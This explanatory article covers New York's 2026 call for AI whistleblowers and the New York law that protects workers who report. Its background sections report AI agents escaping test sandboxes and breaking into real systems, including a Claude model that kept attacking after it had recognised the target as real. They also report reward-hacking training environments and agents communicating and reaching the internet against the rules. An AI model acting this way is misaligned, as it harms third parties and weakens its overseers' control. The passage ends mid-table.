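# The New York Attorney General's September 2026 call for whistleblower complaints about unsafe AI development

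## Why a state attorney general turned to AI workers in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an industry alert urging people with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to file confidential complaints with her office. They can do so through a secure web page, which also accepts anonymous complaints. James did not identify a particular company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, September 17, 2026).

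A whistleblower is someone who uses inside knowledge to report an organisation's wrongdoing or danger. US authorities have relied on whistleblowers for decades in fields such as securities fraud and health-care billing, where most of the evidence is in a company's own records. Getting evidence from inside companies is an even greater problem in AI development, and several examples became public in the summer of 2026.

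### The office and its alert

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. *What Attorneys General Do*, by the National Association of Attorneys General, lists the office's usual work as advising state agencies, representing the state in court, proposing legislation, bringing civil suits on the state's behalf, and acting as a public advocate on matters such as consumer protection and antitrust. Companies most often deal with the office over consumer law, because attorneys general are the primary enforcers of that law within their states, according to the association's *Consumer Protection 101*.

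Most of this enforcement is civil. The state sues a company and asks a judge to order it to stop a practice, repay money or pay a penalty. The state usually has to show only that its version of events is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecution can end in prison, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Attorneys general in every state bring civil enforcement actions, but only those of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island may prosecute any violation of their state's criminal law, according to the association's *Powers and Duties*. In New York, county district attorneys handle most crimes. A worker who sends James a complaint about an AI company is therefore usually supplying material for a possible lawsuit against the company rather than a criminal prosecution.

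Attorneys general can also typically demand documents and testimony before they sue anyone. Tips are especially useful at this stage because they help lawyers make specific demands. A demand for "all records about safety" can lead to a long fight over scope, but lawyers who know that a particular test went wrong in a particular week can ask for the records of that test.

An industry alert has much less legal force than a subpoena or a lawsuit. It is a public notice that tells companies and workers in one industry what an office is watching for and which existing laws it thinks apply. ChangeLab Solutions' *State AGs* (2010), a guide to the office, separates the free publications that attorneys general use to educate the public from the regulations that some of them can pass under consumer law. James's alert belongs with the publications. It creates no new law, so neither companies nor workers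 can violate it, and workers who respond have whatever protection existing statutes already gave them. Through an alert, though, workers can learn that a state office wants to hear from them, and employers can learn that their workers have been told.

### What outsiders cannot see

AI development has no equivalent of the sensor an environmental regulator can put downwind of a factory. A company trains its model on computers it owns or rents, tests it before anyone outside has access, and decides what to write up. Outsiders see the finished product and the company's account of how it was developed.

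Regulators cannot rely on victims to report incidents either, because victims may not notice them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed.

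Problems in training are even harder to detect from outside, because often nobody is injured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic reported that in the spring its staff were building reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards during training, faster than the company could vet them. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating. In a fraction of training runs, the company had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Human reviewers had in some cases approved environments that the automated monitors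 had flagged.

None of this is obviously illegal, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But the staff who worked on the freeze knew about it in April, and the public learned of it at the end of August because the company chose to write a post. For those four months, people outside the company lacked facts relevant to judging whether it was being careful. Companies also decide what to leave out of voluntary accounts. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a technical report on its own summer incident, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) set out the main findings and what the company still had not disclosed.

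Whistleblowers can report only what someone inside a company has noticed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs in late May that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. Some employees therefore knew part of what had happened about eight weeks before anyone outside did, which is the best argument for an office like James's wanting to hear from them. It is less clear that those employees knew how important their information was. A whistleblower at Anthropic would have had even less to report, because neither the company nor its testing partner knew until the July review that the test machines had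 a live internet connection.

### The weeks before the alert

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic made its own disclosure nine days later and acknowledged that OpenAI's had prompted it.

Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. It reasoned that the test instructions had wrongly told Claude it had no internet access, so the model treated real companies as part of the exercise. That explains much of what happened, but one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack in four separate runs after its own written reasoning had identified the target as real. By August 31, Anthropic was describing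 the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An outside reader on July 30 could not have anticipated that revision.

Both companies also described their responses. Anthropic reported that it had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, while it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment before the action runs. Most of the paused training had resumed by September 1, when Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In an effort that began in April, before the disclosures, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and halted most new product features. OpenAI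 called its incident a "warning shot". It locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training, tightened the isolation of its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring what its models write as they reason. It also let two outside groups, the evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, investigate the model's behaviour and publish their own findings. This was a real check, but the findings reached the public five weeks after the disclosure.

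On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI systems that improve themselves. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by Fortune, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately answered the AP's request for comment.

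*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

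In an interview with *Scoop* the next day (Mills, 2026), Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. It is therefore hard to see a financial motive for him to talk up Anthropic's technology. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

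This last admission matters more to a law enforcement office than the size of the audience. Coxon was well placed to observe the incentives he described, and his account may well be accurate. But he described no particular test that a company skipped and no false statement to customers, and without something of that kind a civil enforcer has little to show a judge. He also gave up his job and equity to speak openly, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. A confidential complaint suits someone who knows of something specific and wants to remain employed.

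That same week, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean a halt to training.

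Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other AI CEOs endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared: Elon Musk of SpaceXAI within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI in the early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening, with the caveat that the details needed work. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. In an earlier article, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon.

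Some people doubted the executives' motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the effort was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season tactic. Several days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), another Associated Press story, listed competition at home and with China, the profit motive, and pushback from President Trump as obstacles.

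As part of his plan, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, in effect conceding that outsiders could not yet verify one. Embedded evaluators would see far more than a state regulator does, but unlike an employee with a complaint, they would need the company's invitation, at least until a government required companies to admit them. Amodei asked governments to require this of the other frontier companies.

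The press reported James's alert five days after that Saturday. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* mentions neither Coxon nor the executives, though the alert may have been a reaction to either. James gave a general reason there, saying that her office was monitoring cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks from emerging AI systems, and that the technology's potential did not excuse companies from obeying the law. Her office also had an older reason to take an interest, since it had helped draft the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

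## What the alert asked for and how it was received

The alert was public by the afternoon of Thursday, September 17, 2026. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) reported it at 5:09 p.m. in Capitol Confidential, a Hearst newsletter on New York politics. The fullest report, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, followed at 9:35 p.m. People often date the alert to September 18, perhaps because another local story appeared the next morning, or because 9:35 p.m. in New York is already the next day in UTC, which many websites use for timestamps. This account relies on press reports because the attorney general's own page could not be used.

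### Who should report, and what

James's office aimed the alert mainly at people who work for AI companies, but it also invited complaints from anyone else with information about possible violations. Workers need only have relevant inside knowledge. That seems broad enough to include contractors, people who have already resigned, and engineers at outside firms that test models. Outside testers could be important sources because Anthropic, for example, ran the tests behind its summer incidents with a partner.

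The office is seeking complaints about how companies develop AI products, including conduct that may violate state or federal law. Development presumably covers how a company gathers data, trains and tests a model, and secures its weights. A customer misled by a finished chatbot can file a consumer complaint with the attorney general, but usually can't describe what the company knew before it released the product.

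The word "including" implies that the office is also interested in practices that are dangerous but lawful. Anthropic's trouble with its training environments in the spring is an example. If an employee had reported it in April, the state's lawyers might have struggled to find a law that the company had broken. They could have kept the report to compare with what Anthropic later told customers, since a false statement to customers can be fraud, or used it to argue for new legislation. Neither use would have led quickly to a lawsuit. Reporting a lawful practice is also riskier for the worker, because protection under Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, depends on what the worker reports.

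The press account of the alert mentions three statutes. The first is the RAISE Act, which will let James sue large AI developers that fail to publish their safety measures or to report incidents quickly. Those duties begin only in 2027, so a worker who complained in September 2026 that a company had kept an incident quiet was describing something the act did not yet forbid. The alert could still help enforce the act, because workers who read it will know where to complain once the duties begin.

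New York's SHIELD Act, which was already in force, requires companies to take reasonable measures to secure private data. An engineer who knows that users' personal details are stored in a badly protected database would have an obvious reason to cite it. The third statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It would have been an odd choice for an AI alert before the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It is much harder to determine whether a company violates a hacking law when its model breaks in without anyone's instruction than to determine whether a break-in occurred.

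State officials also said the attorney general's office has broader civil authority over privacy, hacking, fraud and other illegal conduct. This is the office's own view of its powers, and a company it sued could ask a judge to interpret them more narrowly.

Clark summarised the alert as an appeal to employees of AI companies "that may be skirting state law", which could suggest that the office already had a suspect. It may have had one, but James named none, so a worker considering a complaint cannot tell whether the state's lawyers already know about the problem. A worker who assumes they do may wrongly decide that a complaint would add nothing.

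### Filing through the portal

The invitation to people in AI was new in September 2026, but the portal was almost seven years old. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) dates its launch to October 2, 2019. Laguerre's *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (2026) gave the impression that James had built a new system for AI workers. When the portal launched, the office claimed that no other US government agency let whistleblowers send documents and exchange messages electronically without leaving a traceable identity. News organisations had by then used similar systems for several years.

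The invitation fits the portal's original purpose. According to *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (Maimin and McGee, 2019), the office welcomed all complaints but particularly wanted them from industries whose operations were "opaque". It cited as examples its 2018 report on cryptocurrency trading platforms and its investigations of privacy violations and undisclosed data breaches. An AI company that trains and tests its models in private would also be opaque in this sense.

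Law firms described the filing process when the portal opened, and the office may have changed some details since. For example, an engineer may know that her company skipped a security test but told customers it had completed it. To report this, she first downloads the Tor browser, which sends her connection through a chain of relays so that the website cannot see where it came from. She then visits the portal's public page, which directs her to a separate address to open in Tor. There, according to Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places*, she fills out a form describing the fraud or misconduct and uploads any files she wants the office to have.

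Once she has filed, the system gives her a unique code to refer to her complaint in later messages. The office can therefore ask her questions without having her name, phone number or email address. But if she has left no contact details and never returns to the portal, investigators cannot ask her which customers received the false statement or who made it.

In 2019 the form covered misconduct in general, and nothing in the coverage of the alert suggests that the office has added questions about AI, so the engineer would have to supply the context herself. A complaint that "the evals were rushed" means little to a lawyer who has never seen a model evaluation. The engineer would help more by explaining what the test measures, when the company should have run it, what the company told customers and which internal record contradicts that.

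The office can then send her questions, demand records from the company, pass the matter to another agency or leave it alone. A complaint about an AI company does not begin a case. The office's separate form for complaints about federal immigration agents, created in 2025, carries a notice that filing does not initiate a lawsuit, according to Migrant Insider's *New York AG Launches Online Portal to Report ICE Misconduct*.

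If the office pursues the matter, its lawyers would probably use an anonymous account to work out which of the company's records to demand. They would then build the case mainly on those records, because nobody can vouch for an anonymous account in court, and the engineer might never have to testify.

A precise demand for records can expose the whistleblower. If the state asks for the results of one particular test, the company learns that someone who knew about the test has talked, and perhaps only six people knew. Cadwalader's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* (2019) warned when the system was new that even if a whistleblower's name stays hidden, the information itself can help colleagues work out who supplied it. The law firm therefore expected complaints to rise less than some people might think. The problem could be worse at an AI company, where a small team may run an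 experiment and internal systems may record who opened each file. Investigators can disguise their source by asking for a wider set of records, but they lose some of the precision that made the tip valuable.

### Confidential or anonymous

The press used both "confidential" and "anonymous" to describe complaints to the Attorney General's office, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to file. A worker who files a confidential complaint tells the office who she is, and the office limits who else finds out, whereas even the office doesn't learn who filed an anonymous one.

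A confidential complaint is easier to investigate. The lawyers can check that the person held the job she describes, talk to her at length and judge whether she would make a good witness. But she has to trust the office to be discreet and keep its files secure. If the case reaches court, the company may ask for her name, and a judge may have to decide whether to release it.

An anonymous worker runs less of this risk, because officials can't leak or hand over a name they don't have. But her complaint may carry less weight, since investigators can't easily tell an engineer with first-hand knowledge from someone repeating office gossip. Documents help to make her complaint more credible, but they could also identify her. If the company later dismisses her, she may also find it harder to prove that her complaint was the reason, because nobody officially knew she had made one.

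Tor hides the location of a whistleblower's connection from the website, but it does not remove an author's name from a document's metadata or stop monitoring software on a company laptop from recording what she does. An employer may also be able to see that a device on its network is using Tor, even if it cannot see what the device is sending. A worker who files from her desk at work therefore loses much of the protection the portal offers.

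Because the channel is two-way, she can file anonymously, see what the office asks, and give her name later if she decides to trust it. She can't take her name back once she has given it, so an undecided worker has good reason to begin anonymously.

### Earlier appeals to insiders

James had used the portal in much the same way four years earlier. On August 1, 2022, after cryptocurrency prices collapsed, she issued an alert about crypto companies. According to Bloomberg (2022), she asked people to contact her office's Investor Protection Bureau if they believed a company had misled them or if they could not access their accounts. *New York Attorney General Calls for Crypto Whistleblowers to Come Forward* (Schweller, 2022) quotes her as also encouraging workers in the industry "who may have witnessed misconduct to file a whistleblower complaint".

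The method in 2026 was similar. The office issued a public notice directing one industry's workers to a portal it already ran. But it needs insiders much more in AI than it did in crypto, where customers could also supply evidence. In 2022 some crypto companies had stopped withdrawals or gone bankrupt, and their customers knew they could not reach their money. Those customers could provide account statements and the promises that had persuaded them to invest, and an insider could then explain what the executives had known. The reports of the AI alert describe no similar appeal to victims, and victims who had not noticed an intrusion could hardly have answered such an appeal.

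Crypto workers could also report to federal financial regulators, which, as Schweller pointed out, ran whistleblower programmes that covered many kinds of crypto fraud and paid rewards. James's appeal added to this established system.

In May 2024, James's office announced a $2 billion settlement with three companies in the Genesis cryptocurrency group and again asked whistleblowers in the industry to come forward, according to Constantine Cannon's *NY Attorney General Secures Historically Large Settlement with Cryptocurrency Companies* (2024). The settlement is weak evidence that the 2022 appeal had worked, because Genesis had frozen withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy in the meantime, and its customers had plenty of reason to complain without an insider's help. But the repeated request suggests that the office considered such appeals worth making.

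### Reception

The alert attracted very little attention. A search of that week's coverage found only the reports by Clark, FingerLakes1.com and Laguerre, all in outlets that cover New York State or part of it. Clark put the news second in the day's newsletter, after an item on two bills to lift the cap on what state lawmakers can earn from outside jobs. The next item reported that New York's utility regulators had opened a proceeding to learn how the companies they oversee use AI.

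The search found no response from any AI company or trade group and no published criticism of the alert, though this does not mean that the companies welcomed it. James had accused no company by name, so none had to defend itself, and a company that publicly objected to whistleblowing would have looked as though it had something to hide. National reporters were also busy that week covering the AI executives' calls to slow down, a much bigger story than a state official's notice about a portal from 2019.

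For James, the small audience was probably a greater problem than the lack of a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and few of their researchers are likely to read a Utica newspaper. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Coxon and other recently departed employees of AI companies testified openly before the New York City Council on October 5. Their testimony reveals little about whether current employees used the portal, which is for people who do not want to appear at a hearing.

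The public may never learn how many people filed complaints in response to the alert. When the portal opened in 2019, Maimin and McGee noted that the Attorney General's office had not disclosed whether it would track or report any increase in complaints.

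## How New York law protects a worker who reports

A worker who answers James's alert risks her job, and New York's general employment law does little to protect her. Many other states let a worker sue if her employer fired her for exposing something illegal. New York's highest court declined to create such a claim in 1983 and again in 2001, according to the law firm Sanford Heisler, so a New York worker must rely on a statute. In the private sector, that is usually Section 740 of the Labor Law, enacted in 1984.

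Section 740 used to be weak. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law, in relation to retaliatory actions* (2021) shows the old wording beside the new. The old wording protected workers only if the practice they reported actually broke a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. There was an exception for health-care fraud. The law did not protect an engineer who misread the law in good faith, or one who reported a dangerous but legal practice or an illegal practice that endangered nobody.

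Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version of the law on October 28, 2021, and it took effect on January 26, 2022, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections* (2022). A worker now needs only a reasonable belief that a practice either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. Although the change was not about AI, it matters a great deal at AI companies because much of what worries people inside them breaks no law.

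### Whom Section 740 protects, and from what

The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, applies to any employer with at least one employee, so a start-up with five employees has the same duties as OpenAI. It protects people who work for pay under an employer's control and direction. Since 2022 it has also protected former employees, as well as individual contractors who have no employees of their own. Before then, a company could defeat a claim by showing that the worker was a contractor.

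An engineer at an outside testing firm is in a weaker position. Section 740 covers reports about a practice "of the employer", but she works for the testing firm and wants to report a practice of its client. If the firm fires her to please the client, she may have to argue that the firm took part in the practice. Someone who advises an AI company without pay probably isn't an employee. James's alert may therefore have invited complaints from some people whom Section 740 does not protect.

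The 2022 wording protects a worker whether or not the report was part of her duties. This matters for members of a company's safety team, whose job is to find problems, because an employer could otherwise argue that doing their jobs is not whistleblowing.

Retaliation includes more than dismissal. An employer may not suspend, demote, threaten or penalise a worker for a protected report, or discriminate against her in any other way. Cancelling her unvested shares would presumably count as a penalty. Since 2022 the law has also barred employers from harming a former employee's current or future employment. This matters in AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and criticism of a worker by one could reach the others. Nor may an employer threaten to report a worker or her family to the immigration authorities, which could be a worse threat than dismissal for a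 researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on her job.

### Where to report, and when to tell the employer first

Section 740 protects a worker who reports, or threatens to report, a practice to a supervisor or a "public body". It also protects a worker who gives information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, or who objects to the practice or refuses to take part in it.

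Public bodies include legislatures, elected local councils, courts, regulators, government departments and law enforcement agencies, at the federal, state or local level. The attorney general's office clearly qualifies, as does the Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the RAISE Act. Newspapers and social media do not, so a New York worker who posted her warning on X, as Jacob Coxon did, could not rely on these provisions to protect her posts. Neither METR nor the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit are public bodies. A company that fired someone for speaking to them without permission might break a promise, but it would not clearly violate Section 740.

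The most awkward condition is that, before reporting to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the practice and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct it. A supervisor here means someone who directs her work or has managerial authority to fix the problem. A complaint in a large internal chat channel may therefore not be enough, and a short email to the right manager would be much easier to prove.

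This condition makes it harder for a worker who uses the portal to stay anonymous. Suppose an engineer tells her manager on Monday that the company should not have skipped a test, and a month later the state demands the records of that test. The company will have a good idea of who complained. If she files anonymously without telling a manager, she is harder to trace but may lose her legal protection if the company finds out anyway.

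Section 740 has five exceptions to the rule, all added by the 2022 amendments. A worker may go straight to a public body if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead the company to destroy evidence or conceal the practice, that someone would be physically harmed, or that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it.

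That last exception is likely to be the most useful at an AI company. Decisions to shorten a test or delay a disclosure often come from management, so the worker may otherwise have to notify the same people who made them. But "will not correct" is a prediction, and she needs some basis for it. A manager's written refusal would be much better evidence than a hunch that he wouldn't listen.

The duty to tell the employer first applies to a worker's own disclosures to a public body, not to information she gives to an investigation already under way. If James's lawyers open an inquiry and question an engineer through the portal, her answers seem to be protected even if she never went to her manager. It is less clear whether those answers would protect an earlier complaint she made without telling her employer. She could argue that the alert was itself an inquiry into the whole industry, but James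 announced no investigation, and an open invitation to complain seems weak support. It is safer to tell a supervisor first, or to write down at the time why an exception applies.

### A breach of law or a danger to the public

A report about a breach of law can concern any federal, state or local statute, executive order, regulation, or court or agency ruling, even if the breach endangers no one. Examples include an engineer's report of badly secured personal data, a false statement to customers or a violation of the federal hacking law. Breaking a company's own safety policy is not in itself a breach of law. A New York State Senate bill, *Senate Bill S502* (2025), would extend Section 740 to breaches of internal controls, but only those meant to prevent fraud.

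JD Supra's *Employers Beware* explains that, since the amendments, the law has protected a worker who reasonably believed there was a violation, even if none occurred. Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024) quotes a ruling in which a New York appeals court revived a whistleblower's lawsuit by applying the "reasonably believes" wording retroactively.

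Under whistleblower laws with similar wording, courts generally ask whether the worker sincerely held the belief and whether a reasonable person with the same training and information could have held it. Because the second question takes training into account, a court is unlikely to expect a machine-learning engineer to know the limits of consumer law, but it may expect her to read an evaluation properly. If she reports a dangerous result that any competent colleague would have recognised as a software bug, her expertise will count against her.

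The danger ground doesn't require a breach of law, but it sets a demanding standard of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Courts have interpreted this standard mainly in cases about ordinary workplaces. In *Lawlor v Wymbs* (available through Cetient as *Lawlor v Wymbs Inc*), an employee complained in June 2020 that his employer was letting a visitor come in without a mask or social distancing. The court found that the complaint adequately described a substantial and specific danger, which was hardly "mere speculation".

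The court in that case did not require anyone to have fallen ill for the danger to count. But the employee could identify the visitor, the room, the disease and how it spread, and the state had already issued emergency orders about the same hazard. Few AI risks are as well understood. The ruling also came at an early stage, when a court asks only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so it does not show that the employee could have proved his case at trial.

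In another case, construction worker Scott Shevlin said he lost his job for refusing to help break a building-code rule on gates at construction sites. According to the New York Supreme Court's account of his argument, the rule was meant to keep members of the public from walking in and getting hurt. It is easy to see how an open gate could lead to an injury. An AI worker would do well to describe a danger just as clearly, by naming the system, what it can do, who could misuse it or lose control of it, and how people would be harmed.

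The scope of the danger ground on its own is still disputed. In a 2025 case published by the New York State Courts, an employee argued that a visibly sick and possibly contagious colleague endangered both her co-workers and the public health, and the two sides disagreed about what lawmakers had intended by the 2021 amendment. The old law was meant for harms to the public at large, according to Foley's *NJ Previews What May Lie Ahead for NY Employers*, which suggests New Jersey's much more heavily litigated whistleblower law as a guide to how New York's may develop. AI workers should have less trouble showing that a danger is "public" than that it is "specific", since a model can have millions of users.

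The words "health or safety" impose another limit. A model that breaks into a company's servers and copies its files mainly harms property and privacy. Someone reporting an intrusion like those of summer 2026 would do better to rely on a suspected violation of hacking laws, unless the model had reached something like a hospital or a water system.

### Three test cases

**Concealed theft of model weights.** Intruders copy the weights of an AI model. The company's own tests had shown that, without its safeguards, the model gives useful help in making biological weapons. The executives tell nobody outside the company, and a security engineer reports them to James.

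New York law probably protects the worker, mainly because of the danger posed by the model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the test results show what the model can do without them. The concealment increases the danger because nobody outside the company can prepare.

It is hard to identify a law that the company has broken. The theft was the intruders' crime, and the SHIELD Act covers people's private information, which a model's weights normally are not. Even under the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, and if it had assured customers or investors that its models were secure, she could reasonably believe that its silence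 amounted to fraud. She also has a good case for going straight to James, since her superiors already know about the theft and are hiding it.

Suppose a manager cancels a test of whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, to meet a release date. No law requires the test, and the company never told anyone outside that it would run one. The cancellation violates the company's internal policy, but an engineer who objects has no breach of law to report.

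Her protection therefore depends on whether releasing an untested model is itself a danger. The company will argue that the missing test doesn't prove the model is dangerous, since it might have passed. The engineer can answer that a carmaker that stopped testing its brakes would be endangering drivers even if most of the brakes worked. This argument works only if there was reason to expect the new model to fail. If the previous model came close to the company's danger threshold and the new one is far more capable, the danger looks substantial and specific. If the previous model was nowhere near the threshold, canceling the test looks more like bad practice. A court could rule either way in cases between these two, so the earlier test results would be among the most important parts of her complaint.

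She should also raise the matter with a supervisor first, unless she has good reason to think the people who cancelled the test won't reverse their decision. If she refuses to sign the release documents, Section 740 protects the refusal on the same two grounds. From January 2027 her position may be stronger, because a large frontier developer that skips a test promised in its published safety framework could be violating the RAISE Act.

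**A general fear of catastrophe**

A researcher writes to James that AI companies are racing to build systems nobody knows how to control, and that this could kill everyone. She has no particular incident or model in mind.

She probably has no protection under Section 740. The danger she fears is substantial but not specific, because she hasn't tied it to any activity, policy or practice of her employer beyond the fact that it develops AI. Senior people in the industry, such as Evan Hubinger, share her fear, which is good evidence that her belief is reasonable but doesn't make the danger specific.

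The researcher would face the same problem if she took her fear to a public hearing. The New York City Council, where Coxon testified, is a public body, but Section 740 protects testimony only about practices that the worker could have reported in the first place. She would do better to look for an example of what worries her that a state lawyer could investigate, such as a monitoring system that her company switched off during a training run even though the model had earlier tried to escape its test environment. It would be odd if the law protected warnings about small dangers more readily than warnings about the largest one, but a state lawyer can do very little with a forecast.

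### What a worker can win in court

To enforce her rights under Section 740, a worker has to find a lawyer and sue. She has two years from the retaliation to file, up from one year before the amendments, and can ask for a jury. Proskauer's *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* notes that workers previously had no right to a jury trial and could not recover punitive damages.

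If she wins, the court can order the company to give her the job back or to compensate her for future earnings instead, which is known as front pay. It can restore her benefits and seniority, and make the company pay her lost wages and legal costs. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the company acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly. The penalty would be small for a large AI company, but lost pay could be much larger because the law also covers "other remuneration", which might include shares she would have earned.

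The company has a defence if it acted for a reason other than the worker's report. It might say that it dismissed her for poor performance, in a round of job cuts, or for copying confidential files. She then has to persuade a jury that this was a pretext. Timing often matters, because a dismissal a week after she reported looks more suspicious than one a year later. If the court decides that her case had no basis in law or fact, it can order her to pay the company's legal fees.

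Some lawmakers think these provisions are still too weak. The New York State Senate's April 2025 bill, *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), would let a worker prove a violation by showing that her report was a motivating factor in the company's decision, even if it was not the only one. It would also add damages for emotional distress, which the present law does not list. Neither change appears in the text that FindLaw marks as current on January 1, 2026.

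A worker's contract may also weaken her position. Seyfarth's *New York Legislature Passes Sweeping “Anti‑Waiver of Employment Rights Act”* (2026) reports that on May 13, 2026, the Legislature passed a bill to invalidate many contract terms that waive or limit rights under the Labor Law. The bill had not yet reached the governor when the National Law Review (2026) covered it. Workers therefore have reason to check whether their contracts shorten the two-year period for suing or waive a jury trial.

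### Why the RAISE Act has no ban of its own

Published accounts disagree about whether the RAISE Act separately forbids retaliation. It does not, although the first version of the bill did.

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced that version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on March 5, 2025. One section barred large AI developers and their contractors from preventing employees from warning the company or the attorney general about a risk of "critical harm", and from retaliating against those who did. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain criminal conduct by an AI model.

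Lawmakers removed the section before they passed the bill in June 2025. The final version, 6453-B, has no provision on employees, according to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Bores's office said the section was removed because New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

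Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it the following year. The rewrite, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the text of 6453-B and replaced it with a new article. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section on employee protections, does not ban retaliation, and gives individuals no right to sue under it.

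The confusion probably comes from lawyers using the wrong version of the bill. In January, the law firm Jones Walker wrote in the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the statute prohibited retaliation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly reports that the law now has no such protection, but attributes the removal to the March 2026 rewrite, when lawmakers had already removed it by June 2025. Both articles also describe the law signed in December as requiring annual audits, which lawmakers had dropped by June as well. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) has the correct order of events.

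Bores's explanation is only partly convincing. The lost section and Section 740 overlap, but they differ in ways that matter to a worker.

| | RAISE bill as introduced | Section 740 |
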